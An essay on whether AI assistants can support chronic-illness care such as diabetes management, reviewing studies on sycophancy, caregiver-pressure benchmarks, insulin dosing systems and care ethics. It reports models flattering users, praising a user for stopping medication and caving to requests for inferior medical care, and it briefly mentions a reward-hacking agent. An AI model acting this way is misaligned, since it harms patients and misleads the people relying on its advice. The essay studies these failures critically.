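People who describe their plans to an assistant often hope to hear that the plans are good. Training can teach a model to agree with them because it rewards the answers that raters prefer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined the comparisons used in preference learning and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of whether a rater would prefer an answer.

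Users reward agreement too. In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were readier to use it again. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore favour the harmful version.

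Something like this happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI said that training on users' ratings had weakened another training signal that limited sycophancy. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

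The BBC reported that one user told the model about stopping their medication and it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." This is only a user's account of a single conversation, but it resembles the case of the woman who has stopped measuring her blood sugar. A nurse who gave her that reply would be respecting her choice while neglecting her.

Models can also comply with requests that rest on a factual error. Shan Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to write notes telling people to avoid a drug and take another instead, when the two were the same drug under different names. The three GPT models they tested complied every time, although they could match the names. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall the facts, the best of them refused most of the requests.

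### Caregivers who want the wrong treatment

Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested newer models on a situation common in long illnesses, in which one person asks for advice and another has to live with the consequences. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines, divided equally among older people, children and animals, and specified the right care and an inferior alternative for each. A language model then played the caregiver, and the model being tested was told to act as a physician or vet. The caregiver sometimes only asked what to do, and at other times wanted either the right care or the inferior care. The medical facts stayed the same throughout.

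When the caregiver first asked a neutral question, five of the six models tested on all 450 cases gave appropriate advice in 88 to 96 per cent of them. The sixth, Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, did so in 74 per cent. The table covers only the cases in which a model's first answer was appropriate, and shows how often its advice became inappropriate within five exchanges.

| Model | No stated preference | Caregiver wants the right care | Caregiver wants the inferior care |
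|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 2.6% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 5.0% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 16.5% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 20.9% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 74.9% |

Every model gave worse advice when a caregiver wanted the inferior care, while a caregiver who wanted the right care made almost no difference. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the least affected, but its advice was wrong in more than a quarter of cases even without pressure from a caregiver.

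When the caregiver asked for inferior care, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7 per cent of cases at first, 42 per cent by the second exchange and 70 per cent by the fifth. In one conversation it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while still stating its clinical objections.

Tinkering also involves changing the plan during a conversation, so a change of advice is not in itself a fault. Mr Zomer's nurse changed the measuring schedule because she learned something about his building site. In these conversations, however, the patient's medical condition did not change, and the caregiver mostly repeated the request.

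Mishra and colleagues gave some of the simulated caregivers a style, such as showing fear or claiming to know the patient best. These styles mattered less than whether the caregiver wanted inferior care. Without that preference, they raised the rate of inappropriate advice by only 2 to 7 percentage points. When a caregiver wanted inferior care and argued that the right care was not manageable in practice, every model did worse than with any other style. GPT-5.6 Sol gave inappropriate advice in 65 per cent of these cases, compared with 34 per cent when the caregiver simply stated the preference.

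This is discouraging, because a good nurse starts with practical obstacles. She would ask what made the care unmanageable and look for another way to provide it. The model that judged the answers accepted other clinically established options, but the tested models too often dropped the care because of the obstacle.

But some of these failures may have been reasonable compromises. The researchers used guidelines to decide what the right care was before the conversation began. The Danish doctor who departed from a guideline because her patient could not afford the drug might have failed such a test, unless the judge also recognised the cheaper drug as an established alternative. A treatment that a family can keep up may be better than a more effective one that they abandon after a week, but the simulations did not cover what families did after the conversation.

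Mishra and colleagues also tested whether it mattered who wanted the inferior care. In 112 of the cases about older people, the patient could plausibly have asked for advice themselves, so the researchers had the user speak as either the patient or the patient's adult child. The preference raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35 points when it came from the patient and by 33 when it came from the child, a difference well within the margin of error. Patients have a right to refuse good care that their children do not have on their behalf. When the child wanted inferior care and the advice became inappropriate, the models asked about the parent's own wishes, or suggested finding out, in only 13 per cent of the first inappropriate answers. In conversations where the advice stayed appropriate, they did so in 17.5 per cent of the final answers.

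The size of the effect is uncertain. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. On a matched subset, one found that a preference for inferior care increased inappropriate advice by 20 points and the other found an increase of 17, both less than half the 47-point increase the automatic judge found on the same subset. The simulated caregivers were also told to persist, while some real ones would have accepted the first explanation.

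### Advice from other caregivers

Many people who look after a relative with dementia ask other caregivers for advice. For *One Question, Four Voices* (2026), Ni, Park and colleagues collected 85 questions that caregivers had posted in 2023 on ALZConnected, an American online forum. They compared the forum's replies with answers from four physicians and from GPT-4. They also built a system called CareGPT, which searched more than 50,000 forum posts and gave GPT-4 the most relevant ones to use in its answers.

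GPT-4's answers were about 180 words longer than the physicians'. They scored higher than other caregivers' forum replies on almost every measure of support. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 averaged 0.88 for emotional support and the caregivers averaged 0.60. For useful information, GPT-4, CareGPT and the physicians all scored above 0.9, while the caregivers scored 0.69. Another language model, Llama 3.3, assigned the scores. They agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 15 questions, but the human raters were graduate students, not people who had needed the advice.

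The caregivers wrote about things that had happened to them. One recommended putting locks high on the door, which had been the only way that caregiver could get any sleep. Others raised subjects the question had not mentioned, such as whether the family had a financial power of attorney, the legal authority to manage a relative's money. They also asked questions in return. GPT-4 more often opened with sympathy and then gave a numbered list of suggestions. CareGPT wrote in much the same way, although it had the caregivers' stories to work from.

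This comparison favoured the models in some ways. Ni and colleagues asked GPT-4 and the physicians to imagine being in their office with the caregiver, while people on the forum had written as they pleased. The researchers also averaged the scores of individual forum comments, so ten short comments that together covered a problem well could score lower than one long answer. But GPT-4 had only one chance to answer, whereas a caregiver today could continue the conversation with a much better model. None of the 28 measures counted questions, so we can't tell from the study how often anyone tried to find out more before giving advice.

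### Systems that adjust the dose

Researchers have tested a narrower kind of AI system in randomised trials with people with diabetes. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or change a once-daily insulin injection. Half received a smart speaker with a program that asked each day about their insulin and their blood sugar before breakfast, then told them what dose to take. The conversation took about two minutes. The program followed fixed rules and was not a language model.

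After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people using the program had reached their blood sugar goal, compared with 4 of the 16 who had usual care. Half of the program's users had reached the right dose within 15 days. The program changed the dose about seven times per person, while clinicians in the other group changed it fewer than two times. The users' distress about diabetes decreased slightly, and nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. The program could repeatedly check the last few readings and try a slightly different dose, which a clinic with appointments every few months can't do.

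The comparison group had only 1.3 appointments per person during the trial, so the result shows that frequent adjustment is better than infrequent adjustment, but not that the program is better than a nurse who phones every few days. Nayak and colleagues also reported that the program's users took their insulin more reliably, at 83 per cent against 50. They calculated this from the participants' own records, and a missing entry may mean that someone forgot to write down an injection.

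Trials of dose advice for people with type 1 diabetes have had mixed results. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports a trial comparing a system from McGill University in Canada with an app without its automated advice. Among 84 adults who injected insulin, average HbA1c fell from 8.6 to 8.1 per cent with the system and from 8.6 to 8.5 with the app alone.

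Another trial tested a calculator that adapted its advice to each user. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of such trials, this calculator controlled blood sugar no better than an ordinary one. Users accepted 79 per cent of its suggested mealtime doses, compared with 94 per cent of the ordinary calculator's. The reviewers suspect a lack of trust. Some users may also have rejected doses because of something the calculator didn't take into account, such as a long walk planned for the afternoon.

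Automated insulin delivery, in which an algorithm uses glucose sensor readings to control an insulin pump, leaves less for the user to accept or refuse. In a six-month trial with 168 people with type 1 diabetes, published in 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues found that the system increased the time people spent with their glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/l from 61 to 71 per cent of the day. The comparison group, who had a sensor and a pump without the algorithm, stayed at 59 per cent. In a 13-week trial with 319 people with type 2 diabetes who used insulin, reported in 2025, Yogish Kudva and colleagues found that HbA1c fell from 8.2 to 7.3 per cent with automated delivery and from 8.1 to 7.7 per cent without it.

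This would have solved much of Mr Zomer's problem, since he would no longer have needed to prick his finger in a dirty toilet. It might also have made Dirk Gevaert's dilemma easier, because he could have lowered his blood sugar with less fear of hypoglycaemia while driving.

### Who adjusts the target?

In all these systems, a person sets the algorithm's goal. In the trial by Nayak and colleagues, the patient's clinician entered the starting dose, the goal for blood sugar before breakfast and the rules for changing the dose. Clinicians revised these settings for 4 of the 16 users during the trial. If a goal no longer suited a patient, the program would have kept working towards it until a clinician changed it.

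The bionic pancreas, an automated system that American researchers tested in 219 people with type 1 diabetes in 2022, needs little input from its users. They enter their weight at the start, and at meals they enter only whether they are eating their usual amount, more than usual or less than usual. HbA1c fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent among its users and did not change with standard care. Users can choose between three glucose targets, of about 6.1, 6.7 and 7.2 mmol/l. The algorithm calculates each dose but does not assess whether a person who lives alone, or who no longer feels the signs of hypoglycaemia, should switch to the highest target.

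Users also have to fit the system into their day. With many pumps, they have to raise the target an hour or two before exercise, which is easy before a football match but harder for a road worker whose workload depends on the weather. They have to respond to alarms and, every few days, change the tube or patch that delivers the insulin. Henriette Tilstra would not need to prick her finger in a meeting, but she might have to explain why her pump was beeping. The algorithm now does the calculation that clinics found hardest to do often enough, but people still have to work out how to live with the equipment and what level of blood sugar is worth the effort of reaching it.

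Patients could discuss these things with assistants that use language models, but developers have mostly kept such assistants away from doses. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, built one to explain sensor readings to patients, not to decide treatment. This is a sensible precaution, given how easily users can sway models. It also means that a patient can tell such an assistant about the building site, but the assistant cannot change the dose, and the systems that can change it have no way to receive that information.

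### Coaching without a coach

Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) compared an app with human coaches for preventing type 2 diabetes in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*. They randomly assigned 368 American adults, whose blood sugar was above normal but not yet high enough for diabetes, to one or the other. The app, Sweetch, came with a set of scales. It gradually raised users' activity goals and sent messages whose timing and content depended on the user's location, calendar, movement and past behaviour.

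The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a trial that compared an app with a coach. After a year, 31.7 per cent of the people with the app had met the trial's standard, compared with 31.9 per cent of those with a coach. To meet it, they had to lose enough weight or lower their HbA1c, and not develop diabetes. More people also started and completed the app's programme than the coach's. This is strong evidence that software can deliver a standard curriculum as well as remote coaching sessions can. The trial isn't evidence about chatbots, and another review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, found only two small studies of those, mainly about whether people used them and found them useful.

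In other trials, automated systems did better than ordinary care. In *Interactive Virtual Assistant for Health Promotion Among Older Adults*, people with type 2 diabetes who used a smart speaker had an average HbA1c of 7.56 per cent after 12 weeks, against 8.04 with usual care. They also reported looking after their diabetes more consistently. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes Alive-PD, an American programme that set weekly goals and offered tips for solving problems that users had reported. Over six months, HbA1c fell by 0.26 points in people who used it and 0.18 in people who didn't. The tips are the closest thing in these trials to a nurse asking what went wrong, though we can't tell from the small difference in HbA1c whether they helped.

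*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) looked at 151 people from the Sweetch group. The most frequent users of the app had about two and a half times the least frequent users' odds of meeting the standard. Using the app may have helped people meet the standard, but success may also have encouraged them to keep using it. Participants most often said they were helped by the scales and by tracking their weight and activity, not by the adaptive messages that made the app an AI system. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching*, a news report on a further study, stresses how much patients still value a human relationship when they try to change their habits.

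### The steps of tinkering

The following table sorts these findings by what a nurse and a patient do when they tinker.

| Step | Conversational assistants | Dosing and coaching systems |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest something to try | Yes, for food, symptoms and daily habits | Yes, as a dose or an activity goal |
| Watch what happens | Only if the user comes back and reports it | Yes, for glucose, weight or movement |
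| Find out what got in the way | Little evidence | Tips based on users' reports in one programme |
| Change the plan | Yes, but sometimes only because the user insists | Yes, within limits that people have set |
| Revise the target | Untested | The clinician or the user does this |
| Bring in other people | The user carries the messages | Clinicians could see the readings in one trial |
| Let go | Untested | Untested |

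Letting go would be especially difficult to test. A doctor who tells a frail patient to stop aiming for a strict target may use the same words as an assistant that has given in to a tired user. An observer would need to know the patient's history and what had already been tried to tell them apart, and a benchmark of five exchanges doesn't include that information. Mishra and colleagues included cases in which the right care was to withhold a treatment, but the guideline had already settled that.

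The studies also provide the least information about patients like Mr Zomer, who agree to a plan and then come back without results. Cao and colleagues began with 42 patients and left out ten whose diary entries were consistently too brief or had little to do with their illness. Nayak and colleagues excluded people who could not use the program at home on their own, so patients whose main difficulty was the equipment never entered the trial. In the Sweetch group, a quarter of the people Lalani and colleagues analysed opened the app on 34 or fewer of 330 days. The trial's staff did not contact them to ask why, because the aim was to see how the app would perform under ordinary conditions.

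## Could an AI assistant give care of this kind, and should it?

To do what Mr Zomer's nurse did, an assistant would have to notice that he had stopped measuring, find out why, and help him try something else. Judging by Mol's account of the clinic, it would need to remember earlier attempts and follow them up, ask about obstacles, let people revise their targets, know something about the body and the household, hand over to a human, and recognize when to stop. The general assistants of 2026 can partly do most of these things. Companies could probably add more, but an assistant that attends more closely to its users also gains more influence over them, and people who have thought about this disagree on whether companies should do it.

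### What a tinkering assistant would need

The nurse could propose one reading a day because she knew that five readings on one day had failed, and why. ChatGPT can draw on a user's past conversations, so it could have this information too. But software that remembers things for convenience mostly keeps facts and preferences, such as being vegetarian or liking short answers. If it noted that Mr Zomer "doesn't like measuring at work", it would record an obstacle as a preference. The assistant might then stop suggesting that he measure there, even after his employer had put a clean cabin on the site. To support tinkering, its memory would need to include what he tried, what happened and what got in the way, and he would need to be able to correct it.

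Companies have also built ways for assistants to follow up. Since January 2025 ChatGPT users have been able to schedule a message for a later date, and in September 2025 OpenAI added a feature, at first for its highest-paying subscribers, that prepares a morning update from their earlier conversations. An assistant can ask on Friday how the week's readings went if the user arranges it. Mr Zomer already had an appointment at a clinic, and somebody there could have phoned if he had missed it. If a user stops writing, an assistant cannot tell whether he has settled into a routine, gone into hospital or given up.

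OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using checklists written by 262 physicians. In some of these conversations, a good reply has to ask for missing information. Each test ends with the model's reply, so a model can score well by asking what went wrong without ever having to use the answer. Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code. When users revealed the task piece by piece over several messages, the models did on average 39 per cent worse than when they got everything at once, partly because they guessed too early and held on to the guess. Newer models may do better, but people do reveal obstacles piece by piece, and hardly anyone would begin a conversation about blood sugar by describing the toilet on a building site.

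An assistant can easily discuss whether a target of 10 mmol/l is still sensible, but the target is also in the doctor's records and perhaps in the settings of a pump. Suppose a patient and her assistant settle on 12, and she starts injecting a little less insulin. At the next appointment her doctor sees readings above 10 and raises a dose that she isn't taking. If she later goes into hospital and a nurse gives her the full recorded dose, she could have serious hypoglycaemia. So whoever prescribes the insulin has to know about the new target, and the most useful thing an assistant can do is help her prepare to discuss it with them.

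Clinicians also notice things that patients don't know they should report. Mol describes a nurse who feels whether the skin has hardened where Mrs Alzari has been injecting, and a doctor who shakes a patient's hand and finds it clammy. Hardened skin absorbs insulin unevenly, so an assistant that had only Mrs Alzari's erratic readings might suggest a different dose when all she needed was to inject somewhere else. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a health section of ChatGPT to which users can connect medical records and data from fitness apps. This gives the assistant more data, but it still can't feel her skin, so a good assistant would ask her to feel it herself.

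Handing over care works only if someone else accepts it. An assistant can tell a user to phone the clinic, and since July 2025 ChatGPT has been able to use a web browser for paying users, so it may be able to fill in a booking form. That falls well short of the phone call the Danish nurse made for Nadim. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, come closer, because they can alert a parent when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. No comparable system alerts a diabetes nurse when one of her patients runs out of test strips.

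An assistant would also have to leave people alone at the right times. Christian (2025) holds in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* that true care includes helping people to care for each other and to stop needing care. He takes the point partly from E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine meets everyone's daily needs and people forget how to support one another. Since August 2025 ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions. But companies like to report how many people use their assistants each week, and that number falls when someone learns to manage without one.

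### Building care into assistants

Christian thinks the training of AI systems has come to resemble care in some respects. In reinforcement learning, an engineer decides which results earn points, and the system learns to score them, sometimes through a loophole. One program for a boat-racing game drove in circles picking up bonus items instead of finishing the race. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes a person, infers their apparent aim and adopts it. Christian compares this to an 18-month-old who sees an adult with full hands and opens the door. Preference learning gives people the answer a focus group would approve of, so it takes less account of the individual. He thinks none of these methods amounts to care. For example, a system that adopts whatever aim it observes would help a compulsive gambler gamble.

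Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us*, a conference paper of 2024, ask what makes a relationship between a person and an assistant appropriate. Five of the six researchers worked for Google, and an earlier version of the framework appears in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They want a minimum standard that leaves people free to decide what kind of relationship they would like, if any, and they build it from four values that apply to relationships between people:

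- Benefit: something is probably wrong with a relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits.
- Flourishing: the relationship leaves people room to develop over the long term.
- Autonomy: people act on motives of their own. Consent therefore counts only if they are capable of giving it, nobody coerces them, and they know enough.
- Care: people commit themselves to meeting each other's needs, which takes attention to the particular person and situation. The stronger party has to be attentive, responsible and responsive.

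Manzini and colleagues doubt that an assistant can live up to the last value, because if caring involves feeling concern, an assistant can only simulate it. They therefore place the duty of care on the company. In their example, a visually impaired person turns down a support programme because an assistant already helps them find their way around the city. If the company then withdraws the assistant, that person is left without help, much as Mr Gradus was when nobody had parts for his pump. Companies should prepare for this, learn from users what they need, and either work with experts to meet such needs or not try to meet them.

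This has the advantage of making somebody in particular answerable. But it turns care into a matter of company policy and gives less guidance on what the assistant should do from day to day. For that, Manzini and colleagues recommend something like shared decision-making, in which assistants support users' ability to act and help them when they ask, in ways they expect. Mr Zomer, however, had not asked for a new schedule and could not have expected one. The researchers also leave open whether an assistant should follow people's inferred preferences or their longer-term interests. But they warn that if assistants never disagree, people may get used to relationships without friction and come to expect the same from each other. Mol wants professionals to offer a counterweight for a similar reason.

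Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, start from Joan Tronto's care ethics instead. Tronto divides care into four phases, in which someone notices a need, takes responsibility for it, does the work, and finds out how the other person received it. She later added a fifth, "caring with", in which citizens share this work fairly. In a talk at Oxford, Tang (2026) explained how the two had turned these phases into design principles called the 6-Pack of Care. The sixth principle, their own addition, is that each system should stay within one place or community. The Living Library's *Civic AI* describes the aim as many small systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off, in place of a single powerful one.

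Tang's main example concerns fraudulent advertisements in Taiwan that used faked images of well-known people. In 2024 several hundred citizens, selected to reflect the population, discussed the problem in small online groups while AI software transcribed and summarised what they said. According to Tang, 85 per cent endorsed the main proposals, the rest could live with them, and within a year such advertisements had fallen by 94 per cent. Tang attributes the fall to the citizens' voice. The laws that followed gave platforms new duties, including checking advertisers' identities, and probably caused much of the fall, though without the citizens the laws might have been different or come later.

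It is harder to see how this would work for a person with diabetes. An 85 per cent majority can settle a rule about advertising, but not whether a particular woman should measure her blood sugar before lunch. Still, a regional patients' association could run an assistant that told members which hospital answers its phone at night and where to find parts for an old pump, and members could correct its mistakes. The training of today's assistants also leaves out Tronto's phase of finding out how the person received the care. But small organisations would need money and technical staff, and members who depended on an assistant would lose it if their community switched it off.

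### Who may call it care?

Green is also one of the main critics of companies that talk about care. In *AI companies are adopting 'care language'* (July 2026), Green, Donald Macaskill and Anna Steffeney object to passages in Anthropic's constitution about genuine care for users, and to products sold as companions and wellbeing assistants. Macaskill heads Scottish Care, an association of care providers, and Steffeney runs FamTech.org, an American organisation for caregiving technology.

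Their first concern is "care-washing", in which talk of wellbeing and dignity can hide conduct that serves the company. They also fear that people who accept that a machine can care will gradually expect less of care, until the absence of a human being seems normal. Finally, they point out that caregivers, many of them women, have long been badly supported. If powerful companies take over the prestige of caring, governments may treat AI as a substitute for spending money on caregivers. In a shorter version, *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, Green asks health and social care regulators to take a stronger part in overseeing such products.

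Care-washing is a charge about how companies behave, and the essay supports it with general examples, such as assistants that flatter people and systems that collect their data. The essay doesn't show that companies that write about care treat users worse than other companies do. A published promise can help critics, who can compare it with what the company does. Green and colleagues partly accept this, since they welcome proposals that developers publish how their systems should behave, though they also ask for minimum standards and independent oversight.

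Their claim that machines cannot care conflicts more directly with Mol. Green and colleagues say that care is a relationship of presence and trust, and more than a function or practice. Mol treats care as a practice, and insulin, test strips and monitors take part in it without feeling anything. On her account, the important question is what happens to the patient, and whether an assistant feels concern matters about as little as whether a pump does.

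Simply siding with Mol here raises two difficulties. The first is that a nurse's concern has practical effects, because a nurse who worries about a patient in the evening may phone him the next morning. An assistant would need something else to prompt that call, such as a schedule and a person who checks it. The second is that an assistant that writes like a worried friend invites patients to believe it is fond of them, which a pump does not. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues warn in *All Too Human?* that people may form emotional bonds with human-like systems and rely on them too much, harming their privacy and autonomy. Mol's account allows for assistants in care, but it gives a company no reason to let its assistant claim that it cares.

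### Why deferring to the user protects people

The companies' rules mostly leave decisions to users, and there are good reasons for that even if Mol is right about clinics. A diabetes nurse may press a patient because he came to her for treatment, she can lose her licence, and he can complain to the hospital. Someone who asks an assistant for a cake recipe with less sugar has not asked for treatment. An assistant also knows only what people type or upload. A woman who writes that she has stopped pricking her finger may be neglecting her diabetes, or she may have started wearing a glucose sensor, which a nurse would see on her arm.

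A doctor who misjudges when to push does so with her own patients, who can go to a colleague who judges differently, but an assistant makes the same misjudgement wherever people use it. Each week 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health. If it pressed only one in a hundred of them to change their plans, and was wrong one time in ten, it would wrongly press 230,000 people every week.

The company that would judge what people need also has something to sell. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, though it promised to keep them away from conversations about health. Users can usually tell whether an assistant has done what they asked, but they can't easily tell whether it judged their needs correctly, or whose needs it was serving. So a company can more easily abuse a rule that its assistant should do what users need than a rule that it should do what they ask.

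Christian asks on what basis a machine could refuse what a person apparently wants, and considers how parents justify it. Parents have aims of their own, such as keeping a child away from an electric socket. They may also act for the grateful adult the child will become, put the child's higher goals ahead of passing ones, or have a view of what is good for the child. Each of these justifications is risky when a company relies on it. The company's own aims include profit, and it cannot consult a user's future self. Nor does an assistant have the authority to rank a user's goals for him. Dirk Gevaert, for example, is still deciding whether his eyesight matters more than his firm.

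These are strong reasons against an assistant that refuses, presses or quietly withholds options, but much weaker reasons against one that asks a question. If the assistant asks what got in the way, or tells the woman once, clearly, that a plan looks dangerous, she is still free to say that it is none of the assistant's business. The number of users is also a reason to ask. If one in a hundred of those 230 million people needed such a question and never got it, the assistant would neglect 2.3 million people a week. Doing as users ask does not always protect them from the company's interests either, because a company can profit from pleasing people, as the GPT-4o update showed. An assistant can therefore leave the decision to users and still disagree with them, and a good rule would require both.

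### What close attention costs

Even to ask a friendly question, an assistant needs information about the person, and one that remembered what Mol's nurses remembered would hold a great deal of it. To give Mrs Sanders sensible advice, it would have to know about her husband's dementia and his violence. It would then hold a record about a man who cannot consent to it, on a phone that he or their children might pick up. The clinic keeps such notes too, but its staff are bound by professional secrecy and know when to write nothing down. OpenAI says it stores health conversations separately and does not use them to train its main models. Green and colleagues worry that people often cannot see what data companies collect about them or opt out.

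Attention can also make people dependent. When the company Luka removed features from its Replika companions in 2023, some users felt that they had lost their best friend. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. Mr Gradus missed his pump in a similar way, though the pump had kept him alive. Manzini and colleagues argue that companies should not deliberately design assistants to create emotional dependence, for instance by having them say that they missed the user. A patient who relies on an assistant's memory of three years of failed and successful attempts would be dependent in a more practical way. To protect herself, she would need to be able to take that record to another assistant or a new nurse.

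People also need to be able to object when someone steers them. The doctor who asked a woman whether she really wanted to go blind did so face to face, so she could get angry with him, explain herself or find another doctor. Manzini and colleagues note that users' disappointment or anger doesn't put the same pressure on an assistant. An assistant might also conclude from earlier conversations that a user is fragile, and therefore soften its warnings about her feet. She couldn't object, because she wouldn't know it had drawn this conclusion. An assistant that steers people out of concern would have to tell them that it is doing so and which earlier remark led to it.

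### One member of a care team

Mol's book suggests an option between a caring machine and one that only takes orders. She includes devices in the care team and expects all of them to have unplanned effects. "Keep a close eye on your tools," she advises, and adapt them to your needs or yourself to theirs. If an assistant is another device in the team, then the patient, nurse and family do the caring, and part of their work is to watch how the assistant affects everyone else.

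At an appointment, a nurse could ask about an assistant as she would about a new drug, including what the patient asks it and what she has changed since she began using it. A patient who gets her questions answered at night may stop phoning the clinic, and the staff may assume she is doing well. Her husband may stop asking how she is because the assistant does. Or she may come to appointments better prepared and use the time to talk about her job. In *Care at a Distance*, Mol's colleague Pols studied telecare projects, in which nurses follow patients at home through devices. She found that the projects matched neither the industry's hopes nor ethicists' worst fears, because nurses and patients reshaped their care around the devices. Such findings come only from watching people use the equipment.

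Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, consider a more ambitious kind of team member, a network of AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. In a case they take from other researchers, a woman with pelvic pain deals with a network in which one agent acts as general practitioner while others handle surgery, radiology, scheduling and her insurance. Few such networks have been tried in health care, and Ranisch and Salloch call their method informed speculation. Their scenarios are still a good test of Mol's idea, because they show where such a team might stop working together.

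A network of AI agents may include some that serve interests other than the patient's. In hospital Z, everyone who adjusted the treatment worked for the patient's benefit, at least in Mol's purified version. Ranisch and Salloch expect some agents in a network to come from insurers, clinics or database companies, and a coordinating agent to settle conflicts in the background. If an insurer's agent and a hospital's agent agreed on which pump a woman should get before anyone spoke to her, she would have had neither care nor choice. Ranisch and Salloch want developers to identify the points at which patients must be able to decide, and warn that a new "computer paternalism" could arise if patients lack those opportunities.

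Responsibility is another concern. Ranisch and Salloch fear that patients may have to accept effective systems even though no one is clearly responsible when they fail. The Norwegian cancer pathways had this problem without any AI, and a network of agents could divide the work among many more parties. A care team would need one named person who is responsible for what the assistant does and has time for the job. Ranisch and Salloch think overseeing such agents may come to resemble supervising junior colleagues, which would be hard for the doctor in the Danish clinic who was supposed to discharge two patients a day.

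An assistant may also change what patients expect from the rest of the team. Ranisch and Salloch suggest that systems which sound confident and agree easily could pressure physicians to seem equally certain. Mol describes a physician who would not promise patients that they would keep their legs. She could seem cold or badly informed compared with an assistant that is always encouraging, though her honesty was part of what made her care good.

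Ranisch and Salloch argue that the relation between patient and physician need not stay as it is. If its purpose is health, they reason, a new arrangement of patients, clinicians and AI systems may be acceptable when its results are as good or better. Mol would ask which results, because health is out of reach in chronic disease and someone has to decide what to measure. Such an arrangement could keep a woman's HbA1c at 7 per cent while filling her day with alarms. Ranisch and Salloch are closer to Mol on method, since they recommend introducing agents in small, reversible steps so that clinics learn about the effects before they depend on them. A clinic might begin with an assistant that only collects readings and asks how the week went, look at the results with patients after a month, and allow it to suggest dose changes later or not at all.

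General assistants fit this plan badly. A pump stays the same until somebody replaces it or installs an update, but a company can change an assistant for all its users within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so a nurse's assessment of it may be wrong a month later. A pump's maker also has to report serious incidents to regulators, whereas companies say their general assistants are not meant for diagnosis or treatment, which tends to keep these products outside the rules for medical devices. Clinics that noticed harmful effects would need somewhere to report them, and regulators could provide that without deciding whether machines can care.

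The other problem is that many people have no team for an assistant to join. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that about seven in ten of ChatGPT's health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. Someone who writes at two in the morning or can't afford a doctor has nobody to watch what the assistant does. The case for leaving decisions to the user is strongest here, because no one would correct the assistant if it pressed her in the wrong direction. The assistant can still ask what got in the way, and it can help her find a nurse or someone who will pay for the test strips.
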